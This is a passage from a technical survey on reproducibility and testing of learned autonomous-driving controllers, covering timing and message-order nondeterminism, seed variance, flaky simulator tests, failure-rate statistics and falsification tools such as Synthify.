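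*Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, describes two common policies for handling a late steering command, which are to repeat the last command or set it to zero. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a zero command straightens the wheels for 50 milliseconds and leaves the car pointing 0.17 degrees away from the lane's direction. After ten consecutive late commands, the car is 1.7 degrees off and has drifted about 23 cm. Repeating the last command does little harm in the middle of a steady bend but steers the car the wrong way when the road starts to curve in the other direction.

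A late command changes the trajectory even if the network outputs identical bits in every run. Xu and colleagues argue that engineers should calculate how far each pattern of missed deadlines can push the vehicle from its ideal path, rather than treat all misses as equal.

### Messages out of order

Robots and automated cars usually divide their software into components that exchange messages through middleware, such as the widely used Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2). *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo et al., 2026) gives an example in which a detector looks for objects in camera images and a planner computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest objects found. The planner may use the objects found in image 3 in one run, but those from image 2 in another because the detector took slightly longer. If the command based on image 2 causes a fault, the fault may not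 recur when a tester repeats the run.

Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, measured changes in execution order in a benchmark that uses 24 components to imitate a self-driving car's software. They ran it 20 times for a minute each. Its planner has six functions that handle incoming messages. For 12 of the 15 possible pairs of these functions, the share of cases in which one ran before the other shifted by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed completely.

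The delay from the laser scanner to the control signal also varied. After the first five seconds, it averaged 2.8 milliseconds in one run and 87.4 in another. At 30 m/s, a vehicle travels 8 cm in the shorter delay and 2.6 m in the longer one. The scanner and the planner each run on a timer that fires every 100 milliseconds, and ROS 2 doesn't synchronise the timers, so how long a scan waits for the planner depends on when each component started. The benchmark's components do a fixed amount of dummy arithmetic, so the delay might vary more with real networks, whose computing times are uneven.

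Processing commands in the wrong order can be dangerous. Teper and colleagues cite earlier work on Autoware.Auto, an open-source driving system, which found that a car told to stop and then reverse might process the reverse command first and try to reverse while still moving at high speed.

### Variation between training runs

Training programs use random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the examples and, in reinforcement learning, try actions. They compute these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

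In 2018, Henderson and colleagues trained several reinforcement learning algorithms, changing only the random seed between runs of each one, and obtained learning curves that did not overlap, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). A developer could therefore mistake a lucky seed for a better algorithm.

The variation measured in recent work ranges from modest to large. *GzDRL* (2026) reports that five training runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task produced identical networks at every saved stage. Five runs with different seeds had final scores averaging 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7% of the mean.

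*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The average width of the confidence interval across tasks fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because three runs happened to give very similar results and later runs differed.

By contrast, *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes seed variance as small for controllers that learn to reach goals from recorded data. Its mean variances correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 percentage points in the success rate. That spread may be small when comparing algorithms, but it is very large for a car that should leave its lane on fewer than 1 in 1,000 bends. None of these studies shows how much the rate of rare failures varies between seeds.

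Some of the apparent variation between trained networks comes from the tests themselves. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), researchers trained a robot arm by imitation and, in twelve cases, tested the same trained network twice on the same ten placements, sometimes getting different scores. With one method, ACT, networks trained from four different seeds differed no more than chance would explain. Another method, Diffusion Policy, varied the most, both between seeds and between repeated tests of one network. Ten trials can't separate differences between networks from test variation well. A controller that succeeds 80% of the time scores 8 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so a 7 followed by a 9 doesn't indicate that the controller changed.

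Tests are also harder to repeat when a controller learns in operation, because each test can change the weights used in the next. After 100 drives through a bend, engineers may have tested 100 slightly different controllers once each. Restoring the same saved weights before every drive makes the drives comparable, but the results then apply only to those weights, not to the controller after another week of learning on the road.

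### What the remedies secure and what they cost

Engineers can remove most of these variations, at least in simulation. The table lists the claims each remedy supports and the overhead it adds, where researchers have measured it.

| Remedy | What it secures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | The same random numbers, and so identical bits if everything else is fixed | Hides the spread between seeds |
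| Deterministic kernels | Identical output bits on one type of chip | Extra engineering and possibly lower speed |
| 8-bit integer arithmetic | Identical output bits on the ARM processors tested | 2.7% to 8.0% of labels changed, though the networks ran 1.3 to 5.0 times faster |
| Fixed schedule | The same message order and timing, and so the same simulated trajectory and verdict if all computations are deterministic | Average delay of 101 ms, against 2.8 to 87.4 ms without it |
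| Partitioned GPU | Fewer late commands, but none of the five claims alone | Up to 20% fewer images per second on a large GPU, 38% to 45% fewer on a small one |
| Recorded configuration | None alone, but a second team can rebuild the test | Not measured, probably small |

**Seeds.** Retraining with a fixed seed gave repeatable results in the *GzDRL* runs, but only because nothing else had changed. When the lane-keeping engineers add 5,000 images of snow, they get a new network whichever seed they use. To check whether their training method gives consistent results, they need to train with many seeds and record each seed.

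Deterministic kernels always add in the same order. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) examines them as replacements for ordinary kernels in GPU programs, including the options in PyTorch. Yao and colleagues object that getting identical bits from every machine means abandoning mature vendor libraries and redesigning parallel sums by hand. They instead check that each operation's result is within a rounding tolerance, and measured 0.3% extra delay on a language model. In a car, this check could confirm that the right network ran, but it would not guarantee the same trajectory each time, because a sensitive control loop can magnify a difference that the tolerance permits.

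Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in the available bits. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted their networks to 8-bit integers and added the products in 32-bit integers, which can hold the sum of at least 131,072 of them. The small classifier then gave identical bits on all four computers and with both sets of kernels. Two larger networks, tested on 500 images each, also gave identical bits on two processor designs.

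The guarantee does not cover every chip. Some x86 processors, the family found in most PCs, add products in pairs and cap each pair's sum at 32,767. For example, the products 18,000, 18,900, −5,000 and −6,000 add up to 25,900. If the processor pairs the two positive products, it reduces their sum from 36,900 to 32,767, and the total becomes 21,767. If it pairs each positive product with a negative one, the total is correct. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra took this explanation from Intel's documentation and did not test any x86 processors.

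The changed labels in the table come from the loss of precision, and they were the same on every ARM chip. In the small classifier, they were concentrated on images where the network had low confidence. The integer network is in effect a slightly different controller, so tests and proofs of the floating-point version don't fully cover it.

Huang and colleagues have every component read its inputs at a preset time and release its outputs after a fixed delay. In their example, the detector starts at 30 milliseconds and may finish early or late, but its result always leaves at 55 and arrives at 59, just before the planner runs at 60. They prove that the application then always behaves the same way for the same inputs, whatever the chip or the scheduling. The proof assumes that each component's own computation is deterministic, which would not hold if a GPU added numbers in a varying order. The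 approach need not make simulation slow, since their simulator ran up to 228 times faster on 256 processor cores than a sequential one.

Unlike a simulator, a moving car can't wait for a slow component, so this approach works only while the computation finishes within its allotted time. Xu and colleagues note the same limit for a similar scheme.

Teper and colleagues achieved a fixed order with Lingua Franca, a language that orders events by a logical clock. No pair of functions changed order in any of their 20 runs. The delay of 101 milliseconds arose largely because both timers fired at the same instant, so each scan had to wait for the planner's next turn. Engineers can set the offset between the timers, and starting the planner's timer slightly later should shorten the wait. In a smaller example, raising the built-in delay from 0 to 25 milliseconds made the system more predictable, but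 it acted on older data. The median total delay rose from about 10 to 27 milliseconds, while the standard deviation fell from 2.4 to below 0.1 milliseconds.

*RSLCPP* (2026) describes another deterministic version of ROS 2 and includes a strict test for remaining variation. Each function call updates a running number, which is computed from the call's identity, time and input and the previous number. If two calls swap places in a run, the final number changes. The researchers also added random pauses of up to 20 milliseconds to check that computing time did not affect the result.

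**Partitions.** Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, studied several networks running on one GPU, as channels A and B might. They gave each network its own part of the chip and counted late results as a second network's workload rose. On a large NVIDIA A100, hardware partitions kept late results close to zero for a medium-sized network, but a large one still missed some deadlines. On the small Jetson Orin Nano, software partitions failed to isolate the networks because the chip reached its power limit and cut its clock speed by about half. The same method came close to full isolation on a larger Jetson with more power. A partition that works on the test bench can therefore fail in a car with a smaller chip.

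**Configurations.** A useful record includes the weights, seeds, chip, compiler, library versions and schedule. It should state what actually ran, which may differ from what was requested. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra once requested a particular set of kernels, but the engine silently used its default. They discovered this only from the logs of each run and had to discard the comparison.

Engineers who claim only a stable failure rate can leave the variation in place and run enough repeats to measure it. This may be the better test for a car with ordinary middleware, because a deterministic simulation covers only one message order and many will occur in the real car. If the car does not use the fixed schedule itself, its engineers should deliberately vary the delays and record the seed for each run so that they can replay any failure they find. Simulators can still add variation of their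 own.

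## When the same simulated test gives different results

A driving simulator may put the car in a slightly different place on each run, even if the steering network gives identical outputs for identical images. This makes some tests flaky, meaning the verdict or the measured outcome changes when the same test is repeated.

### Sources of variation inside a simulator

Many driving simulators run on game engines. CARLA, an open-source simulator widely used in research, runs on Unreal Engine. The engine repeats a loop in which it reads inputs, advances the physics by a small time step and draws the scene. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains that games often use the duration of the last frame as the next time step. The computed motion then depends on how busy the computer is. Suppose a car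 accelerates sideways at 1 m/s² for one second, and the program updates its speed and then its position at each step. The car moves 52.5 cm with steps of 0.05 seconds and 51 cm with steps of 0.02 seconds.

Rendering can add to the variation. If the engine draws a frame between two physics updates, it may have to extrapolate the positions of the objects. The network then receives a slightly different image and may output a different steering angle.

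Game engines also divide their work among threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time. The operating system decides which thread runs first, so the program that moves the surrounding traffic may read the car's position before the physics update in one run and after it in the next. Some simulators also schedule tasks by the computer's clock instead of the simulated clock, so the same task can happen at different simulated times on slow and fast machines. Delayed messages have a similar effect when the controller and the simulator communicate through middleware.

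Engineers can remove much of the variation, but not all of it, by fixing the time step and the random seeds and running the simulator in synchronous mode. In this mode, the simulator waits for the controller at every step.

### How far the paths deviate

Chance and colleagues measured the variation that remained in CARLA with a fixed time step and synchronous mode. They scripted six short scenarios at a T-junction, in which cars and pedestrians followed waypoints 10 cm apart, and ran each scenario 1,000 times. Other programs loaded the processor and the graphics chip by up to 95%. For each road user at each moment, the researchers computed the standard deviation of its position across the runs. They reported the largest value and considered up to 1 cm acceptable.

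In scenarios with only pedestrians, paths varied between runs by less than a millionth of a millimetre. With two cars that did not collide, they varied by up to 3 cm, or up to 7 cm if a pedestrian was also crossing. The variation reached 31 cm when two cars collided and 59 cm when a car hit a pedestrian. These figures are standard deviations, so some individual runs strayed farther from the average path.

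Collisions and heavy load accounted for most of the variation. The path of a car not involved in the collision with the pedestrian also began to vary between runs, about five seconds after the collision. When the researchers excluded everything after a collision and all runs above 75% load, the largest deviation was 0.98 cm. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at 75% load, but not to the level of an unloaded computer, so competition for the processor explains only part of the effect.

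The scripted cars had no learned controller, so the experiment tests only the simulator. It does not show whether a network that steers using the rendered images would correct these deviations or enlarge them.

In an earlier trial by the same group, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of missing the variation.

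### Soft and hard flakiness

Whether a deviation matters depends on how close the car is to its limit. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) therefore defines two measures. Let f₁ to fₙ be the results of n runs of one test, such as the car's largest offset in each run.

Soft flakiness = max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ)

A test is hard flaky if at least one run passes and at least one fails. In the lane-keeping example, the peaks of 0.82 m and 0.97 m differ by 0.15 m, which is the test's soft flakiness. The test is not hard flaky, because both runs pass.

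The researchers generated random tests for five setups and ran each test ten times. Three setups used CARLA, with different driving systems:

- CARLA's built-in autopilot.
- Pylot, which combines several networks with a conventional controller.
- Transfuser, a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands.

The other two setups used another simulator, BeamNG, with its own autopilot. One placed the car in a small town with other vehicles, and the other placed it on an empty single-lane road. Each setup had 1,000 tests, except Transfuser, which had 100 because its simulations were slow. The table gives the share of hard flaky tests for each requirement.

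| Requirement | CARLA autopilot | Pylot | Transfuser | BeamNG, town | BeamNG, empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 6% | 1% | 40% | 67% | 1% |
| Keep clear of vehicles | 7% | 6% | 4% | 74% | Not tested |
| Keep clear of fixed objects | 16% | 0% | 0% | 33% | Not tested |
| Reach the destination | 4% | 0% | 0% | 23% | Not tested |

The figures for soft flakiness are less informative, because a high share of soft flaky tests can reflect very small variations. A test counted as notably soft flaky if its variation exceeded 5% of the largest variation in any test of the same setup and requirement. The paper's introduction gives the share of such tests as 4% to 68%, and Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) cite that range in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. But the detailed results go up to 98%, for Transfuser's distance from its destination. The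 values of this measure spanned only 0.08 across all Transfuser tests, compared with 2 for the CARLA autopilot, and no verdict changed.

The hard flaky share also does not show how often a test fails. In the BeamNG town, 669 tests broke the lane requirement at least once in ten runs, while running each test once produced 240 failures. If both counts refer to the same tests, as the matching totals suggest, the flaky lane tests failed in about 36% of runs. For distance from other vehicles, ten runs found 744 failing tests and a single run found 712. Most of those tests passed only occasionally.

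The counts for the CARLA autopilot are less consistent. Ten runs revealed 645 tests in which it came too close to another vehicle, while single runs revealed none. A single run can miss a failure only if the test's verdict varies between runs, but only 66 of the autopilot's 1,000 tests had shown a changing verdict for this requirement. The two results can't describe the same behaviour, so the autopilot's figures are weak evidence of how many failures single runs miss.

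Amini and colleagues also watched videos of flaky CARLA tests and classified 40 variations. Only one was physically impossible, with the streets disappearing from under the car. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for instance by suddenly spinning. The other 28 were plausible drives that ended differently. For example, a car hit another vehicle in some runs and avoided it in others. Testers who discard every flaky test would therefore discard possible failures of the controller.

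### Why the measured rates differ

In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) repeated driving tests in two simulators. In CARLA, they split 25 standard routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran each scenario ten times with TransFuser++, a driving network with frozen weights. The number of safety violations changed between runs in 40 scenarios (31%). In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, they used a different driving network, and neither the number of violations nor the vehicles' paths changed between runs in any of the 200 scenarios.

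Osikowicz and colleagues called a scenario potentially flaky if any count changed between runs, so the 31% can include scenarios whose verdict never changed. For example, a scenario qualified if the car collided once in one run and twice in the next, even though both runs failed. In the most variable scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time because of a software bug, but CARLA reported anything from zero to five collisions. The variation mattered more in another scenario, where the car sometimes passed safely through a four-way junction, sometimes blocked the traffic and sometimes crashed.

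Across the flaky scenarios, collisions with vehicles varied much more between runs than lane departures did, with average standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.01 per run. The study attributes all variation to the simulator because the network's weights were frozen, but it did not test this separately. A frozen network's outputs can still vary when a graphics chip adds numbers in a different order.

Researchers working on SDC-Scissor, a tool that selects tests for self-driving cars, found much less flakiness. Between 1% and 5% of their tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and they removed these tests from their data (*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, 2022).

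Besides the definition, the surroundings seem to matter most. The two BeamNG setups of Amini and colleagues used the same simulator and autopilot, but 67% of lane tests were hard flaky in town and 1% on the empty road. Other vehicles amplify small differences, since a car that reaches a junction slightly later may have to stop. The comparison is imperfect because the empty-road setup judged lane keeping by an average over the whole drive. An average varies less than the largest offset, which decides whether the lane-keeping car passes.

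The driving system may also affect how often results change. Transfuser and Pylot ran in the same simulator on similar tests, and Transfuser's lane verdicts changed far more often. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot's conventional controller corrects small errors from its networks. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one system of each kind.

They also conclude that BeamNG is flakier than CARLA, but this is harder to support because the autopilots differed and BeamNG offered no way to fix the types of the other vehicles. None of these studies gives a direct figure for a network that steers by camera images on an empty road.

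### How many runs a flaky test needs

*A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) questioned 335 professionals, about a third of them in the automotive sector, and found that most developers rerun or rewrite flaky tests. Flaky failures were less frequent on automotive platforms for safety-relevant software, but developers on those platforms rated them as highly severe.

The number of reruns needed depends on how often the test fails. Suppose the lane-keeping car leaves its lane in 20% of runs through a particular bend, and the runs are independent. A single run has an 80% chance of missing the fault, and the chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more failures, the engineers need 14 runs, the smallest n for which 0.8ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

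| Failure rate of the test | Chance that one run misses it | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 2,995 |

Studies that run each test ten times miss most tests that fail only 1% of the time, so their rates of hard flakiness are probably too low. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each as a first check, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. This is enough to discover that a simulator is often flaky, but not to rule out flakiness in a particular scenario.

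### Reporting a failure rate

Two failures in ten runs give an estimated failure rate of 20%, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. Engineers should report an interval with the estimate. One common choice is the Wilson interval. If p̂ is the observed share of failures in n runs, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a test fails in two of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 6% to 51%. The interval narrows to 13–29% with 20 failures in 100 runs, and to 18–23% with 200 failures in 1,000. If all ten runs pass, the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 26%.

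The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose the engineers drive 100 different bends ten times each, and the software fails every time on 20 of them and never on the others. That gives 200 failures in 1,000 runs, but the repeats add almost no information about other bends. The interval for new bends of the same kind should use n = 100, which gives 13% to 29%. If the aim is to estimate a failure rate over many roads, it is usually better to use extra simulation time to test new bends than to repeat old ones.

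### Stopping early

Engineers who only want to know whether the car can fail on a bend do not need to fix the number of runs in advance. They can stop at the first failure, or after 14 passes if there is none. This takes 4.8 runs on average when the failure rate is 20%, and all 14 when the car never fails.

A decision between two failure rates can also end early. Suppose a rate of 5% is acceptable for some early prototype and 20% is not, and the engineers accept a 5% chance of error in either direction. With a fixed number of runs, they need 50. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running score instead:

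- Each failure adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39.
- Each pass adds ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17.
- The engineers reject the prototype when the score reaches ln 19 = 2.94 and accept it at −2.94.

Eighteen passes in a row are enough for acceptance. Wald's approximation gives an average of 19 runs if the true failure rate is 20% and 28 if it is 5%. The method saves fewer runs if the true rate is between the two, because the score then drifts slowly.

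The engineers must set the stopping rule before they start. If they recompute an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stop as soon as it looks favourable, the chance of a wrong conclusion rises well above 5%.

### Predicting which tests will vary

Rerunning every test takes a lot of time, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. The classifiers used the test's settings and its measured results. They predicted soft flakiness, where a test is labelled flaky if any of its measures varied notably over ten runs.

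The classifiers reached F1 scores of 85% for the CARLA autopilot, 82% for Pylot and 96% for the BeamNG town. The F1 score combines the share of flaky tests that a classifier finds with the share of the tests it flags that are flaky. Running each test twice and checking whether the results differed scored 54%, 61% and 83%.

However, a useless classifier can get a high F1 score when most tests are flaky. At least 64% of the CARLA autopilot's tests were flaky, so labelling every test flaky would have scored at least 78%. Doing the same for the BeamNG town would have scored at least 81%. Pylot had fewer flaky tests, and its classifier is the most convincing of the three.

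The researchers then used classifiers to decide when to stop rerunning a test. For Pylot, this took 3,631 simulations, compared with 7,391 for a simple rule based on observed differences and 10,000 for running every test ten times. For the CARLA autopilot, it took 4,420 simulations, compared with 5,323 for the simple rule. For BeamNG, it took slightly more than the simple rule. Both the classifiers and the simple rule found failures that were somewhat less severe than those found by running every test ten times.

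Training data for each setup came from 1,000 tests, each run ten times, so the classifier yields a net saving only if the engineers run many more tests on the same setup. Retraining the steering network may change which tests are flaky, so the classifier may then need new data.

### Shortening a failing test

A failure that occurs in one run out of five is hard to debug, because an engineer who sees the test pass after a change cannot tell whether the change helped. Delta debugging, an established method for simplifying a failing test, removes part of the input, runs the test again and keeps the shorter version if the failure persists. If the simulator is flaky, one run is not enough to tell whether the failure persists.

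Valle and colleagues adapted the method to flaky tests. Suppose the lane-keeping car leaves its lane 50 seconds into a drive. The program discards everything after the failure and starts a new simulation from the car's recorded position and heading at 25 seconds. It runs this shorter test 30 times. One statistical test compares how often the shorter and original tests fail, and another checks whether the failures are similar. If both checks succeed, the program tries an even later start. Otherwise, it restores part of what it removed.

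Thirty runs at every step take a long time. A faster version runs each candidate once and continues if the result resembles the original failure. It does 30 runs only when the single run does not reproduce the failure or when confirming the final candidate.

The researchers tried both versions on an industrial elevator controller that makes random choices and a small simulated rover steered by a neural network. They used six full-day records of passenger traffic for the elevator and three circuits for the rover, whose results varied because of the simulator, image processing and middleware. They repeated each method ten times on every test. The shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals. With the faster version, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third.

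The faster version also had a lower median debugging time on all nine tests, although the difference was statistically significant on only three. Another version started from moments when all elevators stood still. It helped in some elevator tests but made no significant difference for the rover, which has few such moments.

Valle and colleagues suggest that shorter tests fail more reliably because they leave less time for irrelevant variation to build up. They did not test this explanation separately. Selection may also contribute, because the method rejects shortened tests that fail clearly less often than the original.

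The shortened test's higher failure rate is useful for debugging, but engineers need the full drive's failure rate to assess the risk. Suppose the car enters a bend too far to the left in 20% of full drives, and then always leaves the lane. A shortened test that starts at this position fails every time, while the full drive still fails in only 20% of runs.

Another approach repeats the test without the simulator. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the messages between the parts of a driving system and used them to rebuild the inputs of its planning module. Tests of the planner alone then detected the same 658 collision failures on every repeat and cut the time to reproduce them by 44% to 78%. Replayed messages work well for reproducing a failure but less well for checking a repair, because a repaired planner would move the car differently and so receive different messages.

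### Agreement between simulators

Testers can also run the same test in more than one simulator, which *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes as a way to reduce flakiness. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) uses an approach called digital siblings, which generates tests separately on two simulators and builds a map for each simulator, grouping its tests by their characteristics. The idea is that a result is less likely to be flaky if both simulators agree on it.

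Counting a failure only when it occurs in both simulators reduces false alarms, but it can also hide real failures. Suppose a quirk in each simulator makes a safe car fail in 5% of runs, independently. The car then fails in both simulators in only 0.25% of paired runs. But if a real fault appears in 20% of runs in each simulator, also independently, it appears in both in only 4% of paired runs, so testers who run the test once in each would miss it 96% of the time. They should first repeat the test enough in each simulator to estimate the failure rates, then compare the rates.

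Comparing the two simulators also cannot reveal an error they share. Suppose each wrongly passes 10% of dangerous tests. If their errors are independent, both wrongly pass 1% of these tests. If half of each simulator's errors come from the same omission, such as leaving out the glare from wet asphalt, that figure rises to about 5.3%.

Agreement between simulators shows that the result does not depend on the details in which they differ. The more their physics, rendering and road models have in common, the less agreement shows. Disagreement can be more informative. If the tests are equivalent and the results differ by more than repeated runs do, at least one simulator must be wrong.

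### From the simulator to the road

A simulator can be repeatable and still wrong. Chance and colleagues distinguish precision (how closely repeated runs match one another) from accuracy (how closely their average matches reality). In tests by Osikowicz and colleagues, MetaDrive repeated every path exactly, but it has no pedestrians or cyclists. The difference between simulated and real behaviour is called the reality gap.

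*SensoDat* (2024), which presents a dataset of simulated drives, notes that drones behaved differently in simulated tests than in real ones, and also varied between simulated runs. *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a small physical vehicle with a camera and a laser scanner to compare four kinds of test: pure simulation, tests with the real vehicle in the loop, tests that mix real and virtual elements, and fully real driving. Such a series can help locate the gap between simulation and reality. If a failure first appears when real motors and wheels replace the simulated ones, the model of the vehicle's motion is a likely cause. Results from a small vehicle may not hold for a full-sized car at 30 m/s, whose tyres and suspension behave differently.

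Comparing only pass/fail verdicts is a weak way to measure the gap between simulated and track tests. If the lane-keeping car fails 3 of 100 simulated runs and passes all ten runs on a test track, the ten passes are compatible with the simulated failure rate of 3%, but also with any other rate below 26%.

The car's path gives more information from the same runs. Suppose its largest offset averages 0.62 m in simulation and 0.74 m on the track, where the ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The 95% interval for the track average is then about 0.70 to 0.78 m, so the simulator underestimates the offset on this bend even though every run passed. If the error is similar on sharper bends, a car that peaks at 0.90 m in simulation would leave its lane on the track.

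## Searching for failures in simulation

Repeated runs show how often the lane-keeping car fails on a given bend, but engineers still have to choose which bends to test. If the car fails on 1 bend in 100,000, it will pass almost every test on a bend picked at random. Researchers have therefore written programs that search for failing tests, often using the result of one simulation to choose the next.

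### From a requirement to a score

A pass/fail verdict gives a search program little to work with, because a car that peaks at 0.3 m and one that peaks at 0.99 m both pass. Engineers can instead write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, and compute a robustness score from it. For "always stay within 1.0 m of the lane centre", the score is

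ρ = min over t of (1.0 − |y(t)|)

The table works this out for a short drive.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset y (m) | 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.72 | −0.94 | −0.60 |
| 1.0 − \|y\| (m) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

The smallest margin is 0.06, so the car came within 6 cm of failing. If it had reached −1.08 m, the score would have been −0.08, and a negative score means a violation. The score covers only the sampled moments, so a car that briefly reached −1.02 m between the third and fourth seconds would still score 0.06.

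The score for "always" is the smallest margin over time, and the score for "at some point" is the largest. When two requirements are joined by "and", the joint score is the smaller of their two scores, which is a problem when the units differ. Suppose the car's heading must also stay within 10 degrees of the lane's direction. With margins of 0.3 m and 8 degrees, the joint score is 0.3, and the heading doesn't affect it until it comes within 0.3 degrees of its limit. A search guided by this score may never push the heading toward that limit.

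### The falsification loop

Falsification is an automated search for an input that makes the score negative. For the lane-keeping car, the input might be the starting offset, the speed, the sharpness of the bend and the crosswind in each second. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, describe a common version based on simulated annealing:

1. The program picks a random input, simulates the drive and computes the score, say 0.40.
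2. It changes the input slightly and simulates again.
3. If the score falls, it keeps the new input. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the new input with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a number called the temperature.
4. It lowers T and repeats until the score is negative or the budget runs out.

Keeping some worse inputs lets the search leave a dead end. At T = 0.05, the program accepts an input that raises the score by 0.04 in 45% of cases, and at T = 0.01 in only 2%. The program doesn't depend on the controller's internals, so it works on a neural network as well as on ordinary code. In a flaky simulator, the same input can get different scores on different runs, which can send the search in the wrong direction.

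The yearly ARCH competition compares falsification tools on shared models. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools, with ten runs per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per run. In one model, a neural network moves a levitating magnet to a commanded position, and the magnet must settle near each new position soon after the command changes. With a tight tolerance, random sampling found a violation in all ten runs, after 39 simulations on average. ForeSee, a tool that directs its search at one part of the requirement at a time, also found a violation in every run, but took 73 simulations on average.

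With a looser tolerance, violations were harder to find. Random sampling found none in ten runs, while ForeSee succeeded in nine, after 326 simulations on average. If the random runs used their full budget, they included 15,000 simulations without a failure. By the 3/p rule, fewer than 1 in 5,000 random inputs then fail, with 95% confidence. This is consistent with ForeSee's result, because following the score can make it easy to reach failures that are rare among random inputs. Some of ForeSee's advantage may come from the shape of its input signals, which the teams could choose.

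On a third requirement for the same model, neither random sampling nor any of the three tools with results found a violation. The network may satisfy the requirement, or the failing inputs may be harder to find. An algorithm called Part-X estimates the probability that failing inputs remain. It divides the input space into regions and fits a statistical model to the scores in each. The estimate assumes that the score changes smoothly within small regions.

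The organisers also checked reported violations by rerunning the inputs. The checker rejected some tests because the tool had exported a throttle angle just below the limit of 61.2 degrees as exactly 61.2. Engineers who want to replay a failure should store its input at full precision.

### Cheap substitutes for the controller

A search may need thousands of simulations, and running the network can take most of the time. When Shi and colleagues ran 50 searches on a simulated self-driving car, the neural network accounted for 79% of the time and the car's motion for 14%. Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a simple formula during the search. For this car, the formula was

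steering = 0.207 × heading angle − 0.313 × distance from the centre line − 0.272

Synthify fits the coefficients so that the formula's output stays close to the network's. When it finds a violation using the formula, it repeats the test with the real network. If the network passes, Synthify adjusts the formula and continues searching.

The researchers compared Synthify with the established tool PSY-TaLiRo on eight systems, running 50 searches on each and repeating the experiment ten times. On a lane-keeping system whose offset had to stay below 0.9, PSY-TaLiRo found no violation in 500 searches, while every Synthify search found one. An engineer using only PSY-TaLiRo might have concluded that the controller was safe. Across all eight systems, PSY-TaLiRo's success rate was 54.5% and Synthify's was 100%. Without the substitute formula, Synthify's rate fell to 51.7%, so the formula accounts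 for most of the improvement.

Synthify also selects which part of a joint requirement to try to violate. It usually picks a part at random and otherwise picks the one with the lowest score so far. Without this step, it still found a violation in every search, but the violations covered 46% of the parts instead of 84%.

The eight systems came from a set of 15. Shi and colleagues left out the other seven because an earlier study had found no violations in them, so the experiment provides little evidence about safer controllers. The lane-keeping network reads four numbers, not camera images, and a formula with a few coefficients could not easily replace a network that steers from images. Synthify also runs the real network only on inputs where the formula fails, so it misses any failure of the network on an input where the formula is safe.

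ARIsTEO, another tool in the ARCH competition, replaces the entire simulated system with a fast approximation, which suits models that take hours to simulate. On the magnet with the tight tolerance, it found a failure in three runs out of ten, while random sampling found one in all ten.

### Searching for likely failures

A falsification tool may report a violation that is too improbable to matter, such as the car leaving its lane when the line detector errs by half a metre at the worst moment. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failures instead. A second program, often a reinforcement learner, chooses disturbances such as gusts and sensor errors at each step. Its reward is the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The sequence with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable one that ends in failure.

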